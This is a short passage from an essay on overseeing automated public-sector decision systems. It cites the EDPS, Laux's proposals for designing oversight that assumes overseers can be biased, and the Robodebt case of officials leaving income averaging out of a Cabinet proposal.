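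A public body could approve a report as carelessly as a caseworker approves a score. The EDPS supports public evaluation before deployment. It also describes Laux's proposal to design oversight on the assumption that overseers may be biased or mistaken. Laux would rotate overseers, have several people decide together, publish test results and let people challenge the oversight in court. Robodebt suggests why such precautions are necessary, since officials who left income averaging out of a proposal to Cabinet might also have left it out of a public report.
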